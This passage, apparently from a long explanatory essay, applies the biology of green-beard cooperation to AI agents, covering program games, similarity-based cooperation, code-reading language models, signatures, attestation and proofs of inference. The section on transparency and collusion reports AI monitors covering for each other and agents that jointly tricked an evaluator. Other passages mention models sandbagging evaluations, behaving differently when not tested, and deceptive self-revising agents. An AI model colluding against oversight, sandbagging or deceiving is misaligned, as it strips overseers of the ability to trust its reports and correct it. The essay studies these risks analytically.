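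Duclaux and colleagues also proved that DupocBot exploits CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its partner will defect. The two programs are identical except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped, and the researchers showed that such a pair must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a partner that defects, so it must be the one that defects, while CupodBot cooperates and gets nothing in return. This holds for any limit on the proof search. A program that cooperates by default can therefore be exploited even if it can read its partner's program.

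Proofs like these are feasible for short programs, but Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do.

### Policies that resemble each other

An agent may know something about its partner's policy without being able to read it. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues let each policy observe only one number, a measure of how differently the two policies make the decision at hand. A trusted mediator might supply the number, or the agents might see that their policies came from the same code.

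Suppose Ann and Bob can submit only threshold policies, which help if the observed difference is no greater than a chosen threshold. The true difference between two policies is the gap between their thresholds. Each policy observes this gap plus its own independent noise, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1.

If Ann and Bob both choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and the observed difference never exceeds 1. Both always help, so with b = 3 and c = 1 each gets 2.

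Now suppose Ann lowers her threshold to 0.9 to help less often. The gap is now 0.1, so she helps only if the noise is 0.8 or less, which happens 80 per cent of the time. Bob has not changed his threshold, but his decision also depends on the gap, so he helps only 90 per cent of the time. Ann saves 0.2 by helping less and loses 0.3 because Bob helps less.

| Ann's threshold (Bob's is 1) | Ann helps | Bob helps | Ann's average | Bob's average |
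|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

If Ann lowers her threshold by x, up to 0.5, her chance of helping falls by 2x and Bob's falls by x. She saves 2xc and loses xb, so she is worse off whenever b is more than twice c. If b were 1.5, she would gain by lowering her threshold. Raising it above 1 would not benefit her, because she already helps every time and the gap would make Bob help less.

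The same reasoning applies to lower thresholds, provided they are equal. If both players choose 0.4, each helps 40 per cent of the time and gets an average payoff of 0.8, and neither can gain by changing alone. Thresholds of 0 or less are also in equilibrium, but then nobody helps. If the noise instead follows a bell curve and b is exactly twice c, equilibrium thresholds must be equal and no higher than the centre of the curve, so even players with identical policies help each other at most half the time.

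#### How much one number can support

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this setting as well. For any outcome that gives each player at least as much as the other could limit them to, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. The measure need only be 0 when both players submit the expected policies and 1 when either submits something else, in which case the other player's policy punishes the deviation. A single number can therefore support the same cooperative outcomes as reading the partner's entire program.

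The measure in this proof can be quite artificial, because it may rate different policies as similar and identical ones as different. For example, with b = 2 and c = 1, the theorem allows an equilibrium in which one player always helps and the other helps two-thirds of the time.

More natural measures rule this out in games like the donation game. Suppose the measure treats both players alike, is lowest when their policies are copies, and gives little information when it is high. If one equilibrium is then better for both players than any other, it gives them equal payoffs, because a player who was doing worse could submit a copy of the other's policy.

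#### Learning to cooperate

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn such policies. They made the prisoner's dilemma harder by replacing the two actions with complicated mathematical functions, so a network had to learn how to cooperate as well as when. Each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. They trained two networks alternately, each to maximise its own payoff against the other.

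In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26. In another 28 runs, Oesterheld and colleagues first trained each network to do well against both copies of itself and randomly generated policies. The networks then partially cooperated in 26 of those runs. The average payoff was about −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

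The early training mattered because a policy of helping similar partners is useful only against a partner with a similar policy. Against a partner that always defects, it does no better than defecting, so training doesn't push a network towards it. Even with the early training, the networks started out cooperating almost fully and lost some of that cooperation when they trained against each other. The experiment is good evidence that networks can keep some of this cooperation once they have it, but not that they would develop it without the early training. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) applies the idea to language models by giving them similarity scores.

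### Gifts that cannot be returned

Similarity-based cooperation looks much like a green-beard effect, since similar agents help one another and leave others out, but Oesterheld and colleagues argue that the two have quite different causes.

When one bearer of a green-beard gene helps another, the first loses 1 and the second gains 3, so the gene gains 2 overall. This is true whatever the second bearer does in return, so there is no dilemma in terms of the gene's spread. Howard made a similar point about relatives in 1988 by adding the two players' payoffs. In the program game, however, Ann and Bob have separate payoffs, and Ann submits a helpful policy only because Bob's policy would help her less if hers were different.

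Green-beard genes and similarity-based cooperation lead to different behaviour when the receiver cannot do anything in return. Suppose one agent can either keep 1 unit of food or give 3 units to another agent that has no decision to make. A green-beard gene spreads by causing its bearer to give the food to another bearer. Similarity-based cooperation predicts that the agent will keep the food, because changing its policy would not affect how the other agent treats it.

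One-way gifts are a useful test only if the principals know in advance which agent will be the giver. Suppose Ann and Bob instead submit their policies before a coin toss decides who can give. Each then has an even chance of receiving 3 or giving up 1, so if both policies help, each player gains 1 on average. Refusing to help would make the other player's policy less generous.

| What the agents go by | What an agent observes | Why cheating fails | Is one-way help predicted? |
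|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A tag that can change separately from the policy | It does not fail, though new tags may spread faster than cheats can exploit them | Only while a shared tag makes the receiver more likely to have the helping rule |
| Green beard | A mark linked to the helping | Losing the helping usually means losing the mark | Yes, because the receiver carries the same gene |
| Similar policy | A reliable measure of how alike the two policies are | Refusing more often makes the policies less alike, so the partner helps less | No, unless either agent might have been the giver |
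| Readable policy | The partner's program or full decision rule | The partner can read the plan to cheat before it acts | No, unless either agent might have been the giver |

### Language models as readers

Programs have not usually been good at reading one another's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which people could submit any program, and every program received its opponent's code. The top three programs ignored the code and played at random.

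Language models are much better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave them the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84 per cent of the time with every name in the code scrambled. Newer models would probably do better.

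Even imperfect reading could support cooperation. Suppose agents help any partner they judge to be a helper, and they judge both helpers and refusers correctly 85 per cent of the time. With b = 3 and c = 1, two such agents average 1.7 each. A refuser that meets one of them gets help by mistake 15 per cent of the time and averages 0.45. Helping would be worthwhile at any accuracy above 60 per cent. However, the 239 strategies came from a standard software library. Someone writing a program to cheat would look for cases that readers get wrong, so accuracy could be much lower against such programs.

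Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the language model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. Each agent repeatedly rewrote its program after seeing its opponent's previous version. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoffs, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive when useful. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often but did not do much better than their opponents.

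The researchers then simulated populations in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the agents that simply maximised their payoffs took over.

It's hard to tell how much readable code contributed to these results, because each program played at least ten moves against its opponent and could respond to what the opponent had already done. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents soon settled on variants of tit-for-tat, and their programs used the opponent's code less as the experiment went on. Lin and colleagues had a language model improve one program in response to another, but they tested this on coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, where cheating is less of a problem.

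#### The open-strategy dictator game

Glass studied one-way help by modifying the dictator game, a standard economics experiment. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and can keep them all or split them equally with a recipient, who has no say. In this version, each player's strategy is a short document in ordinary language. A language model reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Glass assumes that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by only 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43.

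Nine strategies played both roles against each other and against themselves. The winner shared with recipients that would share with it, and scored 59.1. A strategy that always shared scored 48.1, and one that always took everything scored 40.4. Two other language models agreed with the one that originally read the documents on at least 96 per cent of the decisions, so the results do not depend much on which model is used, though they may depend more on the choice of strategies.

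When two copies of the winning strategy met, they could both share or both take, since "share if the other would share" is consistent with either outcome. The language model chose sharing. Two copies of FairBot reach the same result through Löb's theorem, whereas here it depended on how the model happened to interpret an ambiguous rule.

These one-way gifts are consistent with the prediction in the table, because every strategy played both roles. A strategy that kept everything as dictator lost shares as recipient. Glass notes that the results also hold for the expected payoff from a single randomly selected round. A player who knew it would always be the dictator would have no such reason to share.

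Glass also found that strategies can punish each other even when both are designed to support cooperation. The runner-up took from strategies that share with everyone, because they subsidise selfish players. The third-placed strategy took from anyone that would exploit these unconditional sharers. The two strategies therefore took from each other, although both would share with ordinary cooperators.

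### Transparency and collusion

Cooperation among AI agents can harm the people who rely on them. Some safety methods use one AI system to check another, and they fail if the two cover for each other. Duclaux and colleagues model this collusion as mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent is tempted to report the other.

As a motivating example, they cite August 2026 reports of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reports describe agents that worked together to trick an evaluator, and some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. A program game does not easily explain this, because an agent that ends its run may be unable to receive help in return. A shared goal would explain it better, much as a shared gene explains one-way help between bearers of a green beard.

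To study how transparency affects collusion, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, one that always cooperated and one that always defected. The payoffs were those of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. When each program knew exactly which program it faced, every simulated population reached full cooperation, even though universal defection was still an equilibrium.

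Duclaux and colleagues then gave each program only probabilities for which partner it faced. A program cooperated if its partner was likely enough to be one it would choose to cooperate with. The researchers measured transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty about the partner's identity that these probabilities removed.

The change from defection to cooperation was abrupt. In one set of simulations, programs cooperated only if their confidence in their partner was at least 80 per cent. Every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. With a confidence threshold of 50 per cent, a transparency of 0.14 was enough for cooperation, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

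These thresholds come from simulations of a small set of simple programs, not language models. They also depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic about the length of certain proofs. Under the opposite assumption, the programs still cooperated fully at high transparency, but there was no single threshold. The simulations are therefore a poor guide to how much information real agents would need, but they do suggest that agents could gradually learn more about one another with no visible effect and then suddenly begin to collude.

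Duclaux and colleagues also prove a more general result about when information makes no difference. Suppose each player can always find a program that looks the same to its partner but takes a different action. If neither player randomises between programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, so both players defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Tags have this problem. So do tests that cover only some situations, because a program can pass every test and still behave differently in any situation it can tell apart from a test.

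## What a verifiable AI signature proves

Agents will often be unable to read one another's programs, because developers keep them private and nobody can reliably predict what a large neural network will do from the numbers inside it. Cryptography partly makes up for this by letting an agent prove certain facts about itself without revealing its program. Such proofs are much harder to fake than a tag, but whether they give AI systems a green beard that falsebeards cannot copy depends on which facts an agent can prove.

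### Kinds of evidence

#### Digital signatures

An agent signs a message with a private key, a long secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the signed part of the message has changed.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a standard way for automated programs to sign their requests to websites. Each request includes a web address where the agent's public keys are available. The site fetches the keys and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with a private key matching one of those public keys signed the request. As Meunier and Major point out, it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether it has permission for what it requests.

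The signature may also cover only a small part of the request. Agents have to sign the name of the site they are contacting, but they can leave the page and the content they are sending unsigned.

One purpose of the proposal is to let a site recognise a party it has dealt with before. This would help agents earn reputations or return favours, but a green beard has to work between strangers. Between strangers, a signature is only a tag, because an operator can give the same key to a program that helps and to one that doesn't.

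#### Credentials

A credential is an issuer's signed claim about someone or something else. A company might issue one stating that an agent acts on its behalf and may spend up to $500 before Friday. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) describes such a scheme from GLEIF, a foundation that manages company identifiers. Its credentials would show who sent an agent, what the agent may do and for how long.

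According to W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2023), verifying a credential shows that it is authentic and current, but not that its claims are true. If a credential states that an agent helps other bearers, the partner still has to ask how the issuer knows and whether the issuer would gain by lying. A developer that certified its own agents could profit from certifying falsebeards, which carry the credential but don't help other bearers.

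#### Remote attestation

Remote attestation provides evidence about a program running in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. When the program loads, the environment computes the program's hash, a short string that would almost certainly change if any part of the program changed. It then puts the hash in a report and signs the report with a protected key. A distant partner checks the signature and compares the hash with one computed from its own copy of the program.

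The partner has to trust whoever vouches for the hardware, usually its manufacturer or a cloud provider, and has to know which program to expect. A matching hash shows that this program loaded, but someone must have read or tested the program to know what it does.

An agent could try to reuse an old report. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the IETF, the internet's main engineering standards body, describes a common safeguard in which the partner sends an unpredictable number that the signed report must include.

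#### Proofs of inference

A proof of inference shows, without relying on trusted hardware, that a particular model produced a particular output. As *Sable* (2026) defines it, the server first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The commitment is a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. The server then proves that its output is the result of applying a known function to a prompt, a random seed and those weights.

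The seed is needed because language models usually pick their words partly at random. *Sable* specifies a seed that the server did not choose, which would also be important for cooperation. If a model helps its partner nine times out of ten, an operator who could choose the seed could keep trying new ones until the model refused, which would take about ten tries on average. The operator would then have a valid proof that the promised model had decided to refuse.

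These proofs have been slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one inference by Llama-2-7B, a small model by current standards, and 2.36 seconds to verify it. The paper's protocol cuts verification to about 12 milliseconds but increases the proof size from 183 kilobytes to 3.4 megabytes.

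#### Audits tied to a model

An audit can add evidence about behaviour. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) load a model and a set of tests into a trusted execution environment. After the tests, the hardware signs a report that ties the result to hashes of the model's weights, the test code and the test data. When a user later sends a prompt, the environment checks that it has loaded the audited model, then returns the response with a signed record of the model, prompt, response and audit result.

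Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The report could establish, for example, that this exact model gave toxic responses in 2.4 per cent of cases. The prototype processed only 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed version on an ordinary graphics processor. The researchers expect graphics processors with built-in protection to reduce the slowdown to perhaps a factor of five.

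The same method could record how often a model helped marked partners in a donation game. Of the five kinds of evidence, this would come closest to a green beard, because the mark would include a record of helping.

### Deployment in 2026

*Verify an AI Agent*, a practitioner's guide from August 2026, reports that Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI all have signed web requests in production. The proposal by Meunier and Major was still a working-group draft in September. W3C, by contrast, adopted version 2.0 of its credential format as a standard in May 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*.

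Most organisations have much weaker arrangements for their agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as having identities of their own, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys. An API key is a string that, much like a password, gives access to a service. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 article from the US standards agency NIST, notes that such keys do not prove identity because anyone who has one can use it. Many people also share their own login details with agents.

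US standards for agent identity are at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still asking in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how organisations might identify agents and what information an agent's identity should include. Booth (2026) followed in late October with a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

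Trusted execution environments are more established, though mostly for other purposes. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18 per cent of organisations had the technology in production and 57 per cent were piloting or testing it. Those figures cover all uses. Forough and colleagues found no widely established framework for protecting a whole agent, but companies are starting to sell parts of one. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that combines software controls with optional hardware monitoring.

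Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, observe that when agents pass tasks and credentials along a chain of other agents, they rarely verify the trust between them cryptographically. *Sable* lists several obstacles to using proofs of inference on production-size models, including the need to define the model's arithmetic exactly.

As of 2026, the marks that AI agents carry mostly identify an account or an operator. An agent that meets a stranger online can seldom prove which model it is running, let alone how that model treats its partners.

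### The argument for an unfakeable green beard

Better technology could change this, so the more important question is whether an ideal signature would be a green beard. An argument that it would needs four premises:

1. Nobody can forge the mark.
2. The mark covers everything that determines whether the agent helps, including its weights, instructions, memory and tools.
3. An agent with everything the mark covers will help other bearers.
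4. Any change to what the mark covers makes the mark invalid.

If all four premises are true, every agent with a valid mark helps the others that have one, so there are no falsebeards. Howard's MIRROR program satisfies the premises because its mark is its complete text, which is short enough to read. AI agents are far larger, and much of what determines their behaviour arrives after they start running.

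#### Can anyone forge the mark?

This premise is close to true. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the chance of forging a certificate from a trusted computer is negligible (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*).

One objection is that keys can leak and hardware can have flaws. The IETF warns that attackers could forge evidence if they compromised either the protected hardware or the process that installs its keys. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the manufacturer it trusts. But a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then expose confidential data.

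Rare failures would not by themselves stop a green beard from working. If one mark in a thousand were counterfeit, falsebeards would start out rare, and whether they spread would depend on whether they did better than helpers.

The larger difficulty is that a falsebeard doesn't need a forged mark. The *Dictyostelium* mutants without *rapgapB* had a genuine mark and a working receptor, but they stayed out of the stalk. An operator could likewise use its own key and attested hardware to run an agent that accepts help and gives none.

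#### Does the mark cover everything that matters?

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish a model from an agent. A model's identity depends on its weights, architecture and training. An agent's identity also depends on its standing instructions, its tools and the credentials it has received, all of which can change while the model stays the same.

A genuine attestation may cover very little of an agent, as in Jin and colleagues' system, Proof-of-Guardrail. The system is meant to let users check whether a remote agent runs the safety filter its developer advertises. The filter, or guardrail, is public code that checks the agent's inputs and outputs. It is part of a wrapper program, which the hardware measures when the program loads. The developer's private agent, including its instructions, loads afterwards and is not measured. In the experiments, the language model, GPT-5.1, ran on an external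 service outside the protected environment.

Jin and colleagues simulated tampering by altering the guardrail code, the signed report or the agent's response, and verification caught all 210 attempts. The protected environment made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25 to 38 per cent slower. Producing a report took about a tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The computer cost about 18 times as much per hour as an ordinary one that could run the agent.

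But Jin and colleagues insist that nobody should advertise the result as proof of safety. Guardrails make mistakes, and the content filter in their experiments caught only 54 per cent of unsafe examples. Malicious developers can also look for ways around a guardrail, since its code is public. An agent that gave misleading financial news could therefore still have a valid proof. A flaw in the wrapper might also let the private agent bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues recommend limiting the private part to instructions that cannot run as code, and requiring proofs only for guardrails that the wider community considers good.

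If agents used such a proof as a green beard, it would cover the filter but not the part of the agent that decides whether to help.

Proofs of inference can have the opposite gap. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, and the verifier checks the commitment to the weights against the model's announced identity. But the prompt is one of the prover's private inputs, so the proof would be valid whether the hidden prompt instructed the model to help bearers or to exploit them.

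The mark could be made to cover more. Forough and colleagues sketch a design in which one attested environment contains the model, its local memory, its credentials and the checks on its use of tools. External storage and services would still be wholly or partly outside that environment. This gap need not matter, because the mark has to cover only what affects the decision to help. If a fixed rule inside the environment made that decision, for example, an unverified weather service would do no harm.

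#### Identical weights, opposed principals

Suppose a buyer and a seller use agents with identical weights, and each agent can prove this to the other. Either agent could reveal which delivery dates its principal would accept. Doing so would weaken its own principal's position by 1 and save the other side 3, so the two agents are in a donation game. Each principal has told its agent to reveal nothing that weakens the principal's position, so neither agent helps, even with valid proof that their weights match.

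Now suppose every agent in a large market has these weights. Half have instructions to help any agent with the same weights, and half have instructions to accept help and give none. With b = 3 and c = 1, helpers average 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 and falsebeards average 1.5. A proof of identical weights, like a tag that everyone has, doesn't distinguish helpers from falsebeards here.

Some models might help their own copies whatever their principals told them. The mark would then be linked to the behaviour, but a proof of identical weights would not reveal that link. Someone would have to discover it by studying how the model behaves.

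The mark could also include a hash of the instructions. The buyer's and seller's agents would then have different marks, which is correct if only one of them helps. But their marks would differ even if both had the same rule about helping, because one set of instructions names the buyer and the other names the seller.

A better design would separate a public rule about helping from the private instructions for the task. The signature would cover the rule, and partners could ignore the private instructions if they had some assurance that those instructions could not override it.

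#### Do agents with the mark help?

Even if a signature covers every relevant part of an agent, that agent may never help anyone. Allen and colleagues explain that a certificate can show that a particular program produced an output from a particular input, but the data may be wrong and the program may not do what its user intended.

An audit gives some evidence of whether a model will cooperate. Suppose a model helps its partner in all 500 donation games of an audit. If later games are like the tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that the model refuses less than 0.6 per cent of the time.

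Later games might differ from the tests. A model could refuse only when the stakes are higher than in any test, or when it detects that it isn't being tested. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations among the problems for audits. Their protocol also lets a developer audit a compressed copy of a model and then deploy the original, assuming the two are similar enough. That assumption may be reasonable for average accuracy, but it is less so for a refusal that happens only in rare circumstances.

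A more reliable solution is to take the decision away from the model. A public wrapper could give an hour of spare computing time to any partner that proved it was running the same wrapper. If the wrapper were secure, the private agent could not stop the transfer. The wrapper would be much like the readable programs in a program game, with attestation to show that the partner is really running the program.

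Such a wrapper could link the mark to helping, but only for kinds of help that simple code can deliver and check. It could make an agent answer a partner's question, but could not ensure that the answer was honest or useful. The principal might also keep its spare computing time on another machine, so the wrapper would have none to share.

#### Does every change void the mark?

A report from a trusted execution environment describes the software as it was at an earlier moment. The IETF notes that the system's state might change immediately after it produces the report, so partners can only decide how old a report they will accept.

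Suppose an agent starts with instructions to help other bearers, and a partner checks its report. The agent's principal then sends it a message telling it to stop helping outsiders. The program and weights have not changed, so even a new report would contain the same hash. The agent is now a falsebeard with a valid mark, although nobody has forged or stolen anything.

The new instruction need not come from the principal. The agent might find it in a document, or save a note in its memory after a partner treated it badly. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) argues that valid credentials do not show that an agent is still acting within its task, and adds continuous checks on the agent's behaviour.

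The table shows what would happen to each kind of evidence if part of an agent changed.

| Evidence | New weights | New instructions | New memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Still valid | Still valid | Still valid |
| Credential | Valid until it expires or the issuer withdraws it | Same | Same |
| Attestation of a public guardrail | Valid unless the public code fixes the model | Still valid | Still valid |
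| Proof of inference, prompt hidden | Proof fails | Still valid | Still valid |
| Proof of inference, full prompt visible | Proof fails | Partner can see the change | Partner can see anything that enters the prompt |
| Audit tied to weights | Result no longer applies | Result still applies on paper, but the audit did not test these instructions | Same |

More frequent checks would help if they covered the right things. Jin and colleagues produce a new report for every user input, and Schnabl and colleagues start every session in a clean environment with no stored memory. An agent could also add each new instruction to what the hardware measures. But principals want agents that remember things and accept new instructions, and many would not want strangers to see those memories or instructions.

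Proofs of inference also have a timing problem. The proof accompanies an output, so it exists only after the model has decided. It can show that the promised model made the decision, but a partner that must choose at the same time needs to know what the model will do.

Voiding the mark after every change would also bring back MIRROR's problem with exact matches, since correcting a spelling mistake in the measured code would stop agents running the old and new versions from recognising each other. The agents could instead accept a list of approved hashes, but someone would have to decide which versions belonged on it, so the mark would again depend on an issuer's judgement.

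An unforgeable mark is not necessarily linked to behaviour. In the best biological cases, the link exists because the same molecule serves as the mark and takes part in the helping. In AI systems, engineers would have to build the link by making sure that the decision to help depends only on things the mark covers.

### How good do checks need to be?

Even if the link is imperfect, helpers might survive by detecting some falsebeards. A simple extension of the falsebeard model gives a rough estimate of how many they would need to detect.

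As before, a share h of the population are helpers and a share f are falsebeards. Before helping a partner that has the mark, a helper now checks it, and the check exposes a falsebeard with probability q. Helpers don't help partners they have exposed. Suppose for now that checks use no resources and never mistake a helper for a falsebeard.

A falsebeard gets b only if it meets a helper and passes the check, so it averages (1 − q)hb. A helper still receives hb on average, and it gives up c whenever it meets another helper or an unexposed falsebeard. It therefore averages hb − c(h + (1 − q)f). Helpers do better than falsebeards if

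qhb > c(h + (1 − q)f).

When falsebeards are very rare, f is close to zero and the condition becomes q > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, checks have to expose more than a third of falsebeards. If checks expose half of them, the condition becomes 1.5h > h + 0.5f, so helpers do better as long as f is less than h.

The next table uses the same populations as the earlier one for falsebeards, with q = 1/2.

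| Helpers, h | Falsebeards, f | Helper's average | Falsebeard's average | Falsebeard's average without checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

With checks, helpers do better than falsebeards in the first row and equally well in the second. Whichever of the two types starts out more common gains on the other in every generation and eventually takes over.

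More accurate checks can protect helpers against a much larger number of falsebeards:

| Chance of exposing a falsebeard, q | Helpers do better if falsebeards per helper are below |
|---|---|
| 1/3 or less | No number is low enough |
| 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 17 |

#### Mistakes and the cost of checking

These figures are illustrative, and several of the assumptions behind them favour helpers. Real checks would sometimes reject a helper by mistake. If they did so 10 per cent of the time, helpers would lose some of the benefit of meeting one another, and checks would have to expose more than 40 per cent of rare falsebeards instead of a third.

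Checking also uses time and computing power. If each check lowered a helper's payoff by 0.2 in a population where almost everyone was a helper, q would again have to exceed 0.4. Even checks that use very few resources create a second problem, because a helper can save those resources by not checking. Suppose everyone has the mark, q is 1/2 and a check lowers the checker's payoff by 0.02. Checking saves a helper 0.5f on average by preventing gifts to falsebeards, so it raises the helper's payoff only if falsebeards make up more than 4 per cent of the population. Below that level, helpers that never check do better than helpers that check, so falsebeards could persist in small numbers even though helpers that check could eliminate them.

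The model also leaves out reputation, which would favour helpers. If a helper exposed a falsebeard and told others, they could all refuse to help any agent with the same key. This would work less well if the operator could easily get a new key. Under Meunier and Major's proposal, nothing stops an operator from abandoning one web address and starting again at another.

#### What the probability refers to

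Even if attestation detects tampering at a high rate, q can be low. A developer using Proof-of-Guardrail could leave the guardrail intact and instruct the private agent never to help. Attestation alone would expose none of these falsebeards, because there would be no tampering to detect, so q would be zero.

The model also assumes that every falsebeard has the same chance of passing each check. Suppose 60 per cent of a population are helpers, 20 per cent are falsebeards that checks always expose and 20 per cent are falsebeards that checks never expose. Checks still expose half of the falsebeards, and helpers average 1.0 while falsebeards average 0.9. But the falsebeards that are always exposed get nothing and those that are never exposed get 1.8, so the never-exposed kind spreads and q falls towards zero.

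Developers could speed this up by testing their agents against a public check and releasing only those that passed. A useful estimate of q would therefore have to come from agents whose developers had tried to beat the check.

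## What would play the part of the gene among AI systems

The calculations so far assume that an agent with a higher payoff leaves more copies. That is true of a yeast cell, which divides more often when it is well fed. An AI agent that receives help may finish its principal's task sooner, but it does not reproduce. Its success leads to more copies only if someone makes them, and that person could copy several different things.

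*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) lists the biologist Richard Lewontin's three requirements for natural selection. Individuals must differ, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. A green-beard effect also requires that help between bearers lead to more copies of whatever causes the helping.

### Four candidates

#### Model weights

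Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them exactly for almost nothing. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a model which reproduces only by exact copying cannot evolve, because no new variants appear. But rival models already differ, and selection can still act on those existing differences. The basic green-beard calculation requires only bearers and non-bearers whose shares of the population can change, so it works without mutation.

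Developers and the companies that host their models run more copies when customers pay for more. Help between agents therefore spreads the weights if it makes customers better off. Suppose a model shares useful information with its own copies, and each time the customer whose agent shares loses 1 and the other customer gains 3. A customer whose agent gives once and receives once gains 2 overall and so has a reason to choose the model. A customer whose agent usually gives rather than receives would choose another model.

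A customer could do better still by using the same model with an instruction never to share. That agent would be a falsebeard, even though it had the same weights as the copies that share. The model could keep gaining customers as long as some copies still shared, even while sharing was disappearing.

#### Training data and methods

Developers also reuse datasets, training methods and model architectures. Hendrycks counts this as inheritance, because a new model can resemble an older one without having its weights. Rivals imitate successful methods too. *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich's reply to Hendrycks, argues that so much borrowing mixes the lines of descent and weakens natural selection.

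Borrowing could separate a green beard's mark from its helping behavior, as recombination can. A developer might copy the examples that teach a model to display the mark and leave out those that teach it to help. Inheritance through training can also be incomplete. Hintze had a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, teach an offspring from its own output. The offspring acquired an almost exact copy of the text that served as its genome, but only part of its parent's knowledge.

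Help between agents would affect this kind of copying only indirectly. For instance, if agents succeeded by helping one another and developers trained new models on records of successful work, the new models might learn to help.

#### Agent designs and instructions

An agent's design includes its instructions, its tools and the code that connects them to the model. Developers and users copy designs from one another, and some agents now revise their own. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents modify their own code, evaluate the variants and keep successful changes for later generations. This is much closer to ordinary evolution than copying a file of weights is, because every round produces new variants.

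Whether selection rewards helping depends on how agents are evaluated. An agent that takes a coding test alone gains nothing from other agents' help, and time spent helping them could lower its score. In a market, help from others could raise an agent's earnings, but accepting help without returning it would raise them further. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that agents which revised themselves while bidding against one another drifted toward deception, even where honest strategies remained viable. Someone could also easily remove the helping behavior by deleting one line of instructions, while leaving in place the mark that identifies the agent.

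#### The signature scheme

Software companies and website operators copy a signature scheme when they adopt it. Help leads directly to copying here because, if agents help only partners that have the signature, operators have a reason to adopt it, and that reason gets stronger as more agents have it. Agents from unconnected developers could all carry the signature, much as unrelated organisms can carry the same green beard.

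But an operator can adopt a signature to receive help and then give none, and each such falsebeard still adds a copy of the scheme. Helping would spread with the signature only if the two came in the same package. A public wrapper like the one imagined earlier is the best match for a green-beard gene, because anyone who installs it installs both the mark and the helping rule. An operator who uninstalled it would also stop receiving help.

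### Copies of one model

Instances of one model share all their weights, which makes them more like members of a clone than like strangers who share only a green-beard gene. The developer starts each new instance from a stored file, so a successful instance does not become the parent of later ones, just as a successful skin cell does not found a new animal. An instance that helps another therefore gives up no offspring of its own. Selection on the weights depends on total demand for the model.

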